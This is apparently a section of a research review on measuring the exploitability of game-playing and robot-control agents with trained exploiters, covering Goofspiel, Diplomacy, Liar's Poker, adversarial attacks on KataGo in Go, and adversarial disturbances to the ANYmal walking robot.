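Researchers usually want to know which training method produces the least exploitable agents, and the average of the ten seeds would have shown this nearly as well as the best. The least exploitable method was the same under both measures at every checkpoint of both games. In Goofspiel the whole ranking was identical. In Battleship one pair of neighbouring methods swapped places at each checkpoint, but the difference between them was always well within the variation between training runs.

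Two of those three swaps involved NashDreamer with RNaD, which looked better when scored by its average exploiter than by its best one. It also had the widest gap between its average and best exploiters at every Battleship checkpoint. Exploiters succeeded against it less consistently, and averaging over them makes such a target look stronger.

Direct matches between the agents gave very different results from the exploiters. In Battleship, fully trained NashDreamer agents with RNaD beat all four rivals, winning between 57 and 68 percent of games, yet they were the second most exploitable of the five. In Goofspiel, they won 49.7 percent of games against plain RNaD, but the best exploiters won less than half as much against them as against plain RNaD. Using exploiters at all therefore affected the ranking far more than the choice between mean and maximum.

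### The flagged result

Every best-of-ten result passed Holeček and Lisý's check that exploiters do at least as well against a target as the target does against itself. One average result failed it. For NashDreamer with RNaD in Goofspiel at 30,000 steps, the average exploiter scored lower against two of the ten targets than a copy of the target would have.

A researcher with one exploiter could easily have ended up with no usable result here, while the best of ten always passed the check. But the failure occurred with the method that the study found least exploitable in that game. That method's bound of 0.168 may be low partly because 3,000 steps are too few to learn how to beat it. Holeček and Lisý warn that their figures are comparable only with others from the same training budget.

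They could check how much the budget matters by running the same ten exploiters in three smaller games, including a five-card Goofspiel, for which they computed NashConv exactly. This would show what share of the exact value the best seed recovers, although the share could well be lower in the larger games.

### Better exploiters or different ones?

The study doesn't test whether the exploiters trained from the ten seeds found different weaknesses, and total scores can't show whether they did. An exploiter with a lower score may have partly learned the best exploiter's strategy, or fully learned a different strategy that scores lower.

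Goofspiel would be a good game for testing whether the seeds have specialised. Chance decides the order of the prizes and both players see it, so an exploiter could switch between seeds, following one when a high prize comes up first and another when a low one does. If it scored higher than the best single seed on fresh games, the seeds would have specialised, and the bound would rise too. Battleship deals no cards and the target's layout is hidden, so an exploiter could choose when to switch based only on the hits and misses it had seen so far.

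### Three learning algorithms instead of ten seeds

Exploiters that share an algorithm may all get stuck in the same place. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) therefore used three algorithms and kept the best result. Its targets are policies shared by up to 10,000 identical agents. Exploitability here is how much one agent could gain by deviating from the shared policy while all the others follow it.

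One exploiter used PPO. Another used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. The third greedily chose the action with the highest estimated value at the next step. Each had 50,000 practice runs, and further training changed no result by more than 1 percent.

The researchers tested them in three environments:

- Ising model: agents on a grid choose up or down and earn more for matching their neighbours.
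- Gaussian Squeeze: agents share a reward for bringing their combined actions close to a target.
- Battle: two armies fight on a grid.

PPO and the greedy exploiter each reached at least 97 percent of REINFORCE's value in the first two environments and at least 94 percent in Battle. Li and colleagues call the maximum over the three exploiters a tight lower bound. If neither PPO nor the greedy exploiter ever beat REINFORCE, that maximum is REINFORCE's score, and the other two exploiters served as a check on it.

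This check is useful, but weaker than the percentages suggest. In the Ising model, an agent chooses once between two options, so three competent learners should agree. If the percentages refer to total reward, close agreement could also hide a large disagreement about exploitability. For example, if the target would have earned 98 in the exploiter's place and REINFORCE earns 100, an exploiter that earns 97 gets 97 percent of REINFORCE's reward without finding any exploit.

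Different algorithms don't always reach the same score, as Timbers and colleagues showed when they compared two poker methods. When several do, the game may just be easy to exploit fully.

### Quick and thorough exploiters in Diplomacy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) compared exploiters of different strengths in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players manoeuvre armies across a map of Europe. In the no-press version, the players can't talk to each other. One exploiter played against six copies of the target. Each turn, it sampled some orders it could give and some that the copies were likely to give, then chose the orders that led to the best estimated position.

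Their "few-shot" exploiter had access to only a few of the target's sampled moves. It took candidate orders from a network that imitated human players, and its estimates of positions came from a separate training run. The strongest exploiter they found also drew candidate orders from the target's policy and used the target's estimates of positions. Such exploiters won up to 48 percent of games, whereas a seventh copy of the target would win about 14 percent (one in seven).

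As the targets trained, the few-shot exploiter won less, but the strongest exploiter did about as well as before. The weaknesses therefore probably remained but became harder to find quickly. With only the few-shot test, training would have appeared to be steadily removing them.

Later Diplomacy projects also used more than one kind of exploiter. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* used both a trained exploiter and expert humans, who played repeatedly against six copies of the bot. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) used a two-player version of the game to compare an exploiter that treats the target as a black box with one that starts from the target's own networks. Its black-box exploiter trained directly against a target that searches before each move, which is slow. Earlier work had saved time by training against a fast network that imitated the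 searching agent. But an exploiter's winnings against an imitation, like its winnings against a patched target, do not by themselves give a bound on the original's exploitability.

### One exploiter for each seat

In Liar's Poker, players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hands, and a player's position in the bidding order may matter. Dewey and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploiter for each seat against Solly, their Liar's Poker program. In the three-player version, each exploiter played against two frozen copies of Solly for a million steps. The three can legitimately be combined into one exploiter that switches between them according to its seat.

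Against a version of Solly saved after 10,000 training steps, the exploiters earned about 1 unit a round. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Against well-trained versions, they earned about 0.25. Three copies of Solly playing each other would average zero across the seats, so 0.25 is also the average gain from replacing one copy with an exploiter. Dewey and colleagues averaged each exploiter's last ten evaluations, which avoids selecting a lucky evaluation.

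The scores were similar in all three seats, so Solly has no obviously weak position. The three exploiters may still have profited from different mistakes.

The two-player results give a better clue to where Solly goes wrong, because Dewey and colleagues broke them down by the hand Solly held. With three of a kind, the strongest hand, Solly won 90 and 91 percent of rounds against two OpenAI language models but only 70 percent against the exploiter. That hand turns up once in nine deals, or about 110 times in the 1,000 rounds against each opponent, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With two of a kind, Solly won just over 60 percent of rounds against the language models and 45 percent against the exploiter.

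The exploiter may have learned to recognise Solly's good hands from Solly's bids. The language models have their own bidding habits, which could account for part of the gap. An exploiter can't see Solly's hidden cards while playing, but a researcher can sort the results by those cards afterwards to see where the winnings came from. If two exploiters won similar totals but against very different hands, they might have found different weaknesses. Holeček and Lisý could compare their ten seeds in the same way without training anything new.

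## Go: many exploiters against KataGo, mostly one family of attack

A strong Go player can replay two exploiters' games and see whether they rely on the same trick, which total winnings can't show. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published results for 18 exploiters that targeted either KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, or a close relative of it. Although the exploiters began from several starting points and faced several versions of the program, 16 of them attacked in the same general way.

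### Groups, rings and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe.

A cyclic group closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The ring can run out of liberties if the opponent also surrounds it from outside. Its owner can usually defend easily by capturing the stones inside first. Amateurs manage this almost every time, but Go programs far stronger than any human often miss the danger.

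KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 64 visits are enough to make a late-2023 version superhuman. More search changes the moves KataGo plays, so KataGo at 512 visits and KataGo at 4,096 visits are different target agents, each with its own exploitability.

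If each side plays black in half the games, two perfect players would each win 50 percent of them. An exploiter's win rate therefore gives a useful lower bound on the agent's exploitability only when it is above 50 percent, and the bound is at most 50 points.

### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) trained a much smaller network to beat a frozen KataGo network from mid-2022. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The exploiter started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so training began against older, weaker versions and moved to a stronger one each time the exploiter's win rate passed a threshold.

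The exploiter first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules that Go programs use, stones still on the board then generally count as alive, even if human players would agree that they were lost. The exploiter fenced off one corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without clearing them away, so its area didn't count. The exploiter then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games this way against KataGo playing without search. Training the exploiter took 0.13 percent as much compute as training KataGo.

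Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand, adding a rule that it may not pass while passing could still change the result. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, so it was only slightly weaker, and it won all 1,000 games against the pass exploiter.

A second exploiter, trained from scratch against the patched program, found the cyclic attack. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until late in the game, often until the move before the capture. The exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7 percent of games when that program used 4,096 visits. Against the original, unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games.

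The bound for the original KataGo at 4,096 visits was about 47 points out of a possible 50, so further exploiters could raise it by only about 3 points. There was more room for improvement at ten million visits, where the exploiter won 72 percent of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

The exploiter did not need to be good at Go to beat KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the exploiter's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a win impossible.

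KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the exploiter lost every game in a 50-game test, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

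### The later exploiters

Tseng and colleagues, an overlapping team, continued this contest with three kinds of target. The first was KataGo itself, which kept training on cyclic positions. The second was a version of KataGo that they patched in nine rounds. In each round they trained the target against the latest exploiter, then the exploiter against the improved target. They called the exploiters a1 to a9 and the targets v1 to v9. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

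The table includes two exploiters from Wang and colleagues for comparison. The compute column counts all the compute used to train each exploiter, including the training of any earlier exploiter it started from.

| Exploiter | Starting point | Target | Win rate (target's visits) | Share of target's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | Random weights | KataGo, June 2022 | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
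| May 2023 | Original cyclic | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| Gift | Early save of original cyclic | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Continuous | May 2023 exploiter | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Big | May 2023 exploiter | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| a9 | a8, the previous in the series | v9 | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
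| Atari | Early save of original cyclic | v9 | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Stall | Original cyclic | v9 | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last percentage looks alarming only because the transformer program had little training. Adapting the original exploiter to it took 409 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the program itself.

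a9's 42 percent win rate at 65,536 visits is too low to set a useful bound, but it is still good evidence of a weakness, because a9 follows a crude strategy that should almost never beat a superhuman player. At 4,096 visits, a9 won more than half its games. The original KataGo did better, winning 66 percent against v9 with the same amount of search, so the tightest bound for v9 came from an opponent that had never trained to exploit it.

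The exploiters used 600 visits, slightly more than the 512 used by some of their targets. This difference doesn't explain their success, because the gift, atari and stall exploiters still won between 13 and 29 percent of games against 512-visit targets when they used no search.

### What an earlier starting point changed

To find more varied attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained two new exploiters from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic exploiter. The checkpoint came after 164 of that exploiter's eventual 2,223 GPU-days of training, when it could beat KataGo at one visit but had not yet found the cyclic attack.

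The gift exploiter found a new kind of attack, in which it sets up a position where KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two, a gift no human would offer. KataGo would then need to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the exploiter's stones that had looked dead survives, and KataGo loses the game.

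The atari exploiter, which played against v9, again attacks rings. It is named for the stones it leaves in atari all over the board, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It steers v9 into building a ring held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them that an opponent normally can't cut. Near the end, it threatens to cut one of these joints. v9 fills the gap, which uses up the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring.

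One of the two attempts produced a new kind of attack, which is encouraging, but the two exploiters faced different targets, so their starting points may not explain the difference. The effect of the starting point is clearer across all 18 exploiters. Fourteen started from an exploiter that already used the cyclic attack, and all 14 kept using it. Of the four that started without it, two found it and the other two found the pass and gift attacks. The patch against the pass attack helped by ruling out the easiest exploit for the next run.

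The exploiters that added variety were weaker. Neither exploiter that started from the early save did well against a deep-searching target. Tseng and colleagues suggest that starting from an exploiter that already beats such a target may steer training away from fragile tricks. The stall exploiter doesn't fit this explanation, because it started from the full cyclic exploiter and still won only 5 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

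Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand give another reason to treat the gift attack as a separate weakness. The cyclic attack works best when KataGo searches little around the ring. The gift attack needs KataGo to search the area around the gift enough to rate it highly, but not enough to reach what follows. Pelrine could make the gift attack work at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. With the big exploiter's version of the cyclic attack, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third try.

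KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions the gift exploiter sets up, although the exploiter never beat the June 2022 network, even at four visits. The exploiter had apparently learned to steer only one network into those positions.

### One weakness or many?

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the continuous and gift exploiters to the program's training. This allowed a patch test, which checks whether one exploit still works after a repair aimed at another. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. The gift exploiter, which had won 91 percent at 512 visits, lost all 200 games.

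The big exploiter beat this repaired network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network, the version before the repair, at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the continuous exploiter. The repair almost completely stops the continuous exploiter but not the big one, so by the patch test they exploit different weaknesses.

To a person, the continuous exploiter and the big exploiter seem to use the same attack. Both attacks build a ring, and both can be beaten by capturing the stones inside it. They differ mainly in shape. The continuous exploiter makes nearly the same arrangement inside the ring every time, while the big exploiter draws KataGo into a large, oblong ring.

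The nine rounds of patching produced many more variants of this kind. The a2 exploiter put a very large group inside the ring. From a4 to a6, the exploiter first claimed an area of its own, then let the target come in and cut off the stones at its edge. In a7 and a8, the inside group included kos, places where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The a9 exploiter used a small diamond. Each target learned to beat the exploiter it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, and usually beat all the earlier ones too, but it was still vulnerable to the next shape.

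The number of weaknesses these attacks reveal depends on why one is counting. A developer who repairs a program by showing it examples needs a separate repair for each variant, so counting every variant is realistic. For someone studying KataGo's underlying weaknesses, most of the variants count as one, because they exploit its mishandling of cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, a reader wondered whether the newer attacks worked by delaying the damage until a few moves beyond KataGo's search. KataGo's developer replied that the atari attack and the one on the transformer were still attacks on cyclic groups.

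The order of the repairs may also affect the count of weaknesses. The a9 exploiter beats all nine patched targets, so its version of the attack may be the most general. Nobody trained a target against a9, but if one were trained and also resisted a1 to a8, the patch test would suggest one weakness instead of up to nine.

Success against targets an exploiter did not train on can be just as lopsided. a9 trained only against the patched series, but it won 66 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits. The continuous exploiter, which trained against that network, won only 5 percent of games against v9. Testing in only one direction would have been misleading about how much the two targets' weaknesses overlap.

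### Why rings keep coming back

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and then combines the results, might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe. Such a test could fail on a group that forms a large ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a transformer to see whether it would avoid the weakness.

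The program reached roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. Its exploiter still won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits by capturing rings. Even the original cyclic exploiter, which loses to amateurs, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits with no further training. Wang and colleagues had seen similar results with two other strong programs, where the exploiter won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

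These results make the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent that tests how it judges rings of stones. This would explain why exploiters of different programs find the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues couldn't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. Their exploiter was trained from an earlier one that already used the cyclic attack, so the experiment shows that the transformer program shares the weakness but gives little evidence about what else an exploiter trained from scratch might find.

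### Runs that got stuck

Exploiters a5, a6 and a8 did badly whenever their targets used 16 visits or more, but a9 beat v5, v6 and v8 even at 4,096 visits. A researcher who had trained only a5, a6 and a8 would have concluded that v5, v6 and v8 were fairly secure.

Two of these failures may reflect short training, since a6 and a8 each had just over 300 GPU-days, compared with 1,005 for a9. Short training is a less likely explanation for a5, which had 862. Tseng and colleagues think exploiters can get stuck refining the first attack that partly works. The continuous exploiter may be a milder case of this. It trained for 1,098 GPU-days beyond its starting point and settled on a narrow, rigid version of the attack. The big exploiter trained for 293 GPU-days from the same starting point and was stronger against the continuous exploiter's own target at 65,536 visits.

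The three exploiters of v9 are the closest this work comes to a population, because they all attacked one frozen target from different starting points. At 4,096 visits, atari won 4 percent of games, stall 5 percent and a9 59 percent. Testing with only atari or only stall would have made v9 look almost impossible to exploit at that level of search. The choice of exploiter mattered far more here than the choice of seed did in Goofspiel or Battleship, although a9 also had much more training. All three relied on rings, so the extra exploiters raised the best win rate without revealing a new kind of weakness.

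During training, a stuck exploiter is hard to distinguish from a slow one. The original cyclic exploiter made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The atari run improved steadily and then levelled off, and Tseng and colleagues could not say whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

Starting from a strong player didn't help either. In one run the exploiter began as a copy of KataGo, and its win rate had not changed after 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had clearly improved.

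### Patching in sequence or training in parallel

Instead of training many exploiters at once, one can patch the target after each exploit. Exploiters trained in parallel against the same target can all find the same easy trick. Patching removes that trick, so the next exploiter has to find a different one.

How much the next exploit differs from the last depends on the patch. The rule against early passing removed the whole pass attack, and the next exploiter found an unrelated weakness. Training on examples of the cyclic attack removed only the versions in the examples, and later exploiters mostly found other versions. Starting each exploiter from the last one probably made them more likely to do so. A researcher looking for new kinds of weakness would do better to patch as broadly as possible and restart from an exploiter that hasn't learned the old attack. The gift exploiter came from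 a run of roughly this kind.

Over nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the targets. The first defence stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. With the compute used for the nine attacks, Tseng and colleagues could have run about 17 exploiters in parallel, each with as much extra training as the big exploiter had, or trained two of the original kind from random weights. They didn't compare these approaches, so it isn't known which would have found more.

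A parallel population can also finish in the time of a single run, whereas each round of patching can start only after the previous one ends. Patching changes the target, which by the ninth round was somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, though still superhuman. An exploit found in a late round may depend on a fault that the patches introduced.

Tseng and colleagues remain hopeful that a large enough collection of attacks could make a Go program secure, since defending against any one fixed exploiter takes little compute. They call for faster ways to train varied attacks. Their results give this hope mixed support. At high visit counts v9 was harder to beat than the original KataGo, but new attacks on the official program did not need steadily more compute. The May 2023 exploiter needed 1,155 GPU-days of extra training to win 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. A year later, the big exploiter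 needed only 293 to win 75 percent against a network with nearly five times as much training on cyclic positions. The later exploiter had a better starting point and improved training settings, so this doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to exploit, but it does suggest that adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training was not closing it off.

### Attacks and defences since 2024

All of these win rates are against networks that newer ones have replaced. The exploiters described above trained against networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo's website lists stronger models released in March and April 2026. The site doesn't report how the new models handle cyclic groups.

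In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a defence that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers so that the program can process both local shapes and the whole board. They played 30 games from each of 24 openings, all taken from games by the original cyclic exploiter and with a ring already on the board. The exploiter succeeded in 23.9 percent of games, compared with 70.4 percent against a purely convolutional network.

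The improvement is large, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against their program. KataGo's May 2023 network had also learned to beat the original exploiter, and then lost nearly half its games to a retrained version. The 23.9 percent is better read as a measure of how well the new network evaluates rings it has already been led into. A new exploiter might find a shape that the network evaluates less well, or a different kind of attack.

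Human players still describe tricks of this kind. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play badly (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke said the idea came from using very weak programs to fight strong ones, and that it works even after giving the program nine handicap stones. Pelrine had already done that by 2023, so Ke may have been describing the old attack. The report doesn't give the program's version, so it's unclear whether the 2026 networks share the weakness.

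## Robot controllers: changing what the exploiter is rewarded for

Many of the Go exploiters kept refining the first attack that worked. Changing the exploiter's reward is one way to get a different result from the next run. Researchers can reward it for causing a different kind of failure, which directs the search towards a different weakness. Or they can keep the definition of failure and add a bonus for exploring, so that the exploiter is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre attack. Both changes add terms to the reward, but they affect what the final score measures in different ways. Research on robot controllers offers a detailed example of each.

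A robot that walks alone has no opponent, so the exploiter instead disturbs it, for example by pushing it or distorting its sensor readings, within limits the researcher sets. The counterpart of exploitability is the greatest harm that any disturbance within those limits could cause. The harm one exploiter causes is a lower bound on this maximum.

### Attacking a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a controller that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The exploiter could interfere in three ways:

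- Steering commands: up to 0.5 metres per second forwards, backwards or sideways, and up to 0.5 radians per second of turning.
- Orientation errors: up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw.
- Forces on the feet: up to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a large bottle of water.

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. These limits are realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor. No single kind of disturbance could topple the robot, but any two together could. An exploiter that used only commands and orientation errors also destabilised the real robot. When the researchers scaled its orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and in reality.

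Ordinary testing would probably have missed such weaknesses. On a simpler controller, four standard tests with pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a trained exploiter toppled the robot every time. Variety among human attackers was no substitute for training an exploiter. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three managed it. The fastest took an average of 4 seconds, compared with 1.4 for a trained exploiter.

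### Paying for different failures

At each time step, the exploiter's reward was

−alive + c_orient × g_z + c_shake × (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c_torque × Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_limit,j − 1)

The alive term is 1 until the robot fails, so the exploiter loses a point for every step the robot survives. g_z measures orientation, from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it is on its back. The ω terms are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, so they reward shaking. The last term adds up how far each joint's torque, or turning force, exceeds a soft limit. A separate penalty on the exploiter's network encouraged smooth attacks, because exploiters trained without it flipped between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

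By changing the weights, Shi and colleagues got three different failures:

| Reward term | Falling over | Self-collision | Excess torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orientation | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaking | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 5 | 0 | 20 |

In the self-collision case, the robot's body hit one of its front legs. In the torque case, a knee motor exceeded its limit when the robot landed on a single foot.

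The torque weight changes how much the exploiter gains from a fall. With a weight of 20, a total overload of 5 percent earns 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, which cancels the alive penalty. With any larger overload, the exploiter earns more by keeping the robot upright and under strain than by ending the episode. With the weights for falling, the exploiter loses 1.1 points for each step the robot stays upright, so the overload would have to reach 22 percent to offset that loss.

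### Why the opposite of the robot's reward failed

A more common approach is to make the game zero-sum by giving the exploiter the negative of the robot's reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, training converged but the robot didn't fall. Much of the reward for walking depends on how closely the robot follows commands and how little torque it uses. A fall gives a reward of zero, but a robot that keeps walking badly keeps collecting penalties, so the exploiter did better by making the robot walk badly than by toppling it.

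The search hadn't necessarily failed, because a developer who cares about the robot's total reward would want this exploiter. Its score is a lower bound on how much reward an attack can take away. But the exploiter is a poor test of whether the robot can fall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which also attacks a simulated ANYmal, does use the opposite of the robot's reward, to avoid designing another. That robot earns points for forward speed and loses a few for torque, so a fall probably loses it a lot of reward.

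Shi and colleagues also removed terms from their own reward. With every term, the exploiter needed 240 training iterations to learn to topple the robot. Without the orientation and shaking terms it needed 650, and without the torque term 720. Without the alive term it never succeeded. The alive term defines the goal, and the other three mostly help the exploiter reach it sooner.

### One strategy per run

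Each training run converged on a single attack strategy, although the controller may have had several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues considered training with different random seeds, but argued that this gives no control over which attacks appear, so they varied the reward weights instead. They didn't train a population that differed only by seed, so their argument is untested on this robot. They also show only one example for each set of weights, so it's unclear how reliably the weights produce the intended failure.

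The weights give less control than they appear to in the table. The self-collision reward contains only the alive term, which rewards the exploiter for ending the episode by any means, so nothing in it specifically targets collisions. Without the posture and torque terms, the exploiter happened to find a collision.

A single strategy can still adapt to circumstances. One exploiter that could sense the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs, then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, it attacked directly. A switching exploiter is meant to provide this kind of behaviour, but here one network learned it without a population.

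Shi and colleagues also used patching to find a second weakness. They trained a simple controller without sideways pushes, and an exploiter learned to topple it by pushing to one side. After they retrained the controller against that exploiter, a new exploiter succeeded by pushing to the other side. These are two weaknesses by the patch test, but a developer might count them as one, since both could come from the controller's lack of practice with sideways pushes.

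The researchers repaired the competition controller by including the exploiter in 5 percent of its practice. A new exploiter then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. They don't report any new attempts with the self-collision and torque weights, so the repaired controller may still have those weaknesses. Other researchers make such repairs by training agents against populations of adversaries.

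### What a new definition does to the bound

An exploiter trained to overload motors gives a lower bound on how much overload an attack can cause. Its score doesn't improve the bound on how often an attack can make the robot fall, because overload and falls are different quantities. For the same reason, the highest of the three exploiters' training scores would be meaningless.

An exploiter trained for one kind of failure can still help set the bounds for the others. For example, a researcher could rerun the torque exploiter and count how often the robot falls, which would give a valid lower bound on falls. Measuring all three kinds of failure for all three exploiters would give nine results, and the highest result for each kind would be its bound. That result would probably come from the exploiter trained for that failure, but any exception would raise the bound.

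Falls and self-collisions are also fairly easy to compare, because both end the episode and the alive term rewards both equally. The exploiters for these two failures could compete on how soon they end the episode. On that measure, the orientation and shaking terms only guide the search, much like an exploration bonus.

### Four bonuses for exploring

An exploration bonus rewards the exploiter for trying new things while leaving the definition of failure alone. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, compared four such bonuses in a method called IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy). Their targets were mostly simulated robots, and the exploiter added small errors to the robot's observations. It trained to maximise

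J_attack + τ × bonus

where J_attack rises as the robot succeeds less often, and τ sets the weight of the bonus. In the formulas below, d(s) is how often situation s arises under the current exploiter.

- State coverage: −Σ d(s) ln d(s). This is the entropy of the situations. It is highest when the exploiter spreads the robot's time evenly over many of them.
- Policy coverage: −Σ ρ(s) ln ρ(s), where ρ adds up d over every version of the exploiter so far. It favours situations that have been rare throughout training, and not just recently.
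- Risk: −Σ d(s) × ‖s − s*‖. This rewards the exploiter for bringing the robot close to a chosen bad situation s*. Zheng and colleagues used the robot's starting state, since a robot that stays there achieves nothing.
- Divergence: Σ d(s) × KL(π, π_m). KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Here it compares the exploiter's actions with those of a second network, π_m, which imitates the exploiter's earlier versions.

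The method measures the distance from each situation to a near neighbour among those it has recorded, and treats a large distance as a sign that the situation is rare. It can't count visits because robots rarely reach exactly the same situation twice.

None of these bonuses depends on how one exploiter differs from another. Policy coverage and divergence reward an exploiter for differing from its own past behavior, so two runs with the same bonus could still end with the same attack.

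### Keeping the bonus from taking over

An exploiter can earn a large bonus by exploring without harming the robot much. Zheng and colleagues therefore added an optional step, which they call bias reduction, that lowers the weight of the bonus when the attack gets worse. The weight is

τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

and λ starts at zero, so the bonus starts at full weight. After each training update, λ changes by −η × (J_new − J_old), where the two values of J are the attack's success after and before the update, without the bonus. The constant η sets how strongly λ responds, and λ can't fall below zero.

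Suppose η is 5 and the attack's success rate falls from 60 to 40 percent. Then λ rises from 0 to 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the weight of the bonus halves. If the attack recovers fully, λ returns to 0 and the bonus returns to full weight. But an exploiter stuck on a mediocre attack isn't getting worse, so the bonus can stay at full weight and keep distracting it.

Even then, the harm that the exploiter does to the robot is still a valid lower bound, though a loose one.

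### Does one bonus do best?

The hardest targets included robots trained with WocaR, a method that estimates an agent's worst-case reward during training and tries to raise it. The table shows the robots' average reward under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack without a bonus is SA-RL, an earlier method.

| WocaR robot | No attack | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
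|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 2,140 | 1,646 | 2,917 | 1,832 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 | 3,178 | 2,874 | 2,740 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 | 4,026 | 4,782 | 4,759 |

The strongest attack reduced the reward by 54 percent for Hopper, 34 percent for Walker and 38 percent for HalfCheetah, using a different bonus for each. The attack without a bonus reduced it by 49, 31 and 29 percent, so the best bonus added only 3 to 9 percentage points.

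Zheng and colleagues tested 22 targets of this kind, including robots with other defences or none. The best of the four bonuses beat the attack without a bonus on 15 of them and tied on three. This is weaker evidence for the bonuses than it seems, because if all five attacks were equally good and differed only by luck, the best of the four with a bonus would still beat the attack without one 80 percent of the time, or on about 15 of the 19 targets without a tie.

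Looking at policy coverage alone avoids most of this problem. The attack with this bonus beat the attack without a bonus on 13 targets, lost on seven and tied on two. It never lost by more than 70 points, but it won by more than 100 on nine targets, which suggests that the bonus helps. The risk bonus did worse on average than no bonus for all four kinds of robot, but it produced the strongest attack on three targets.

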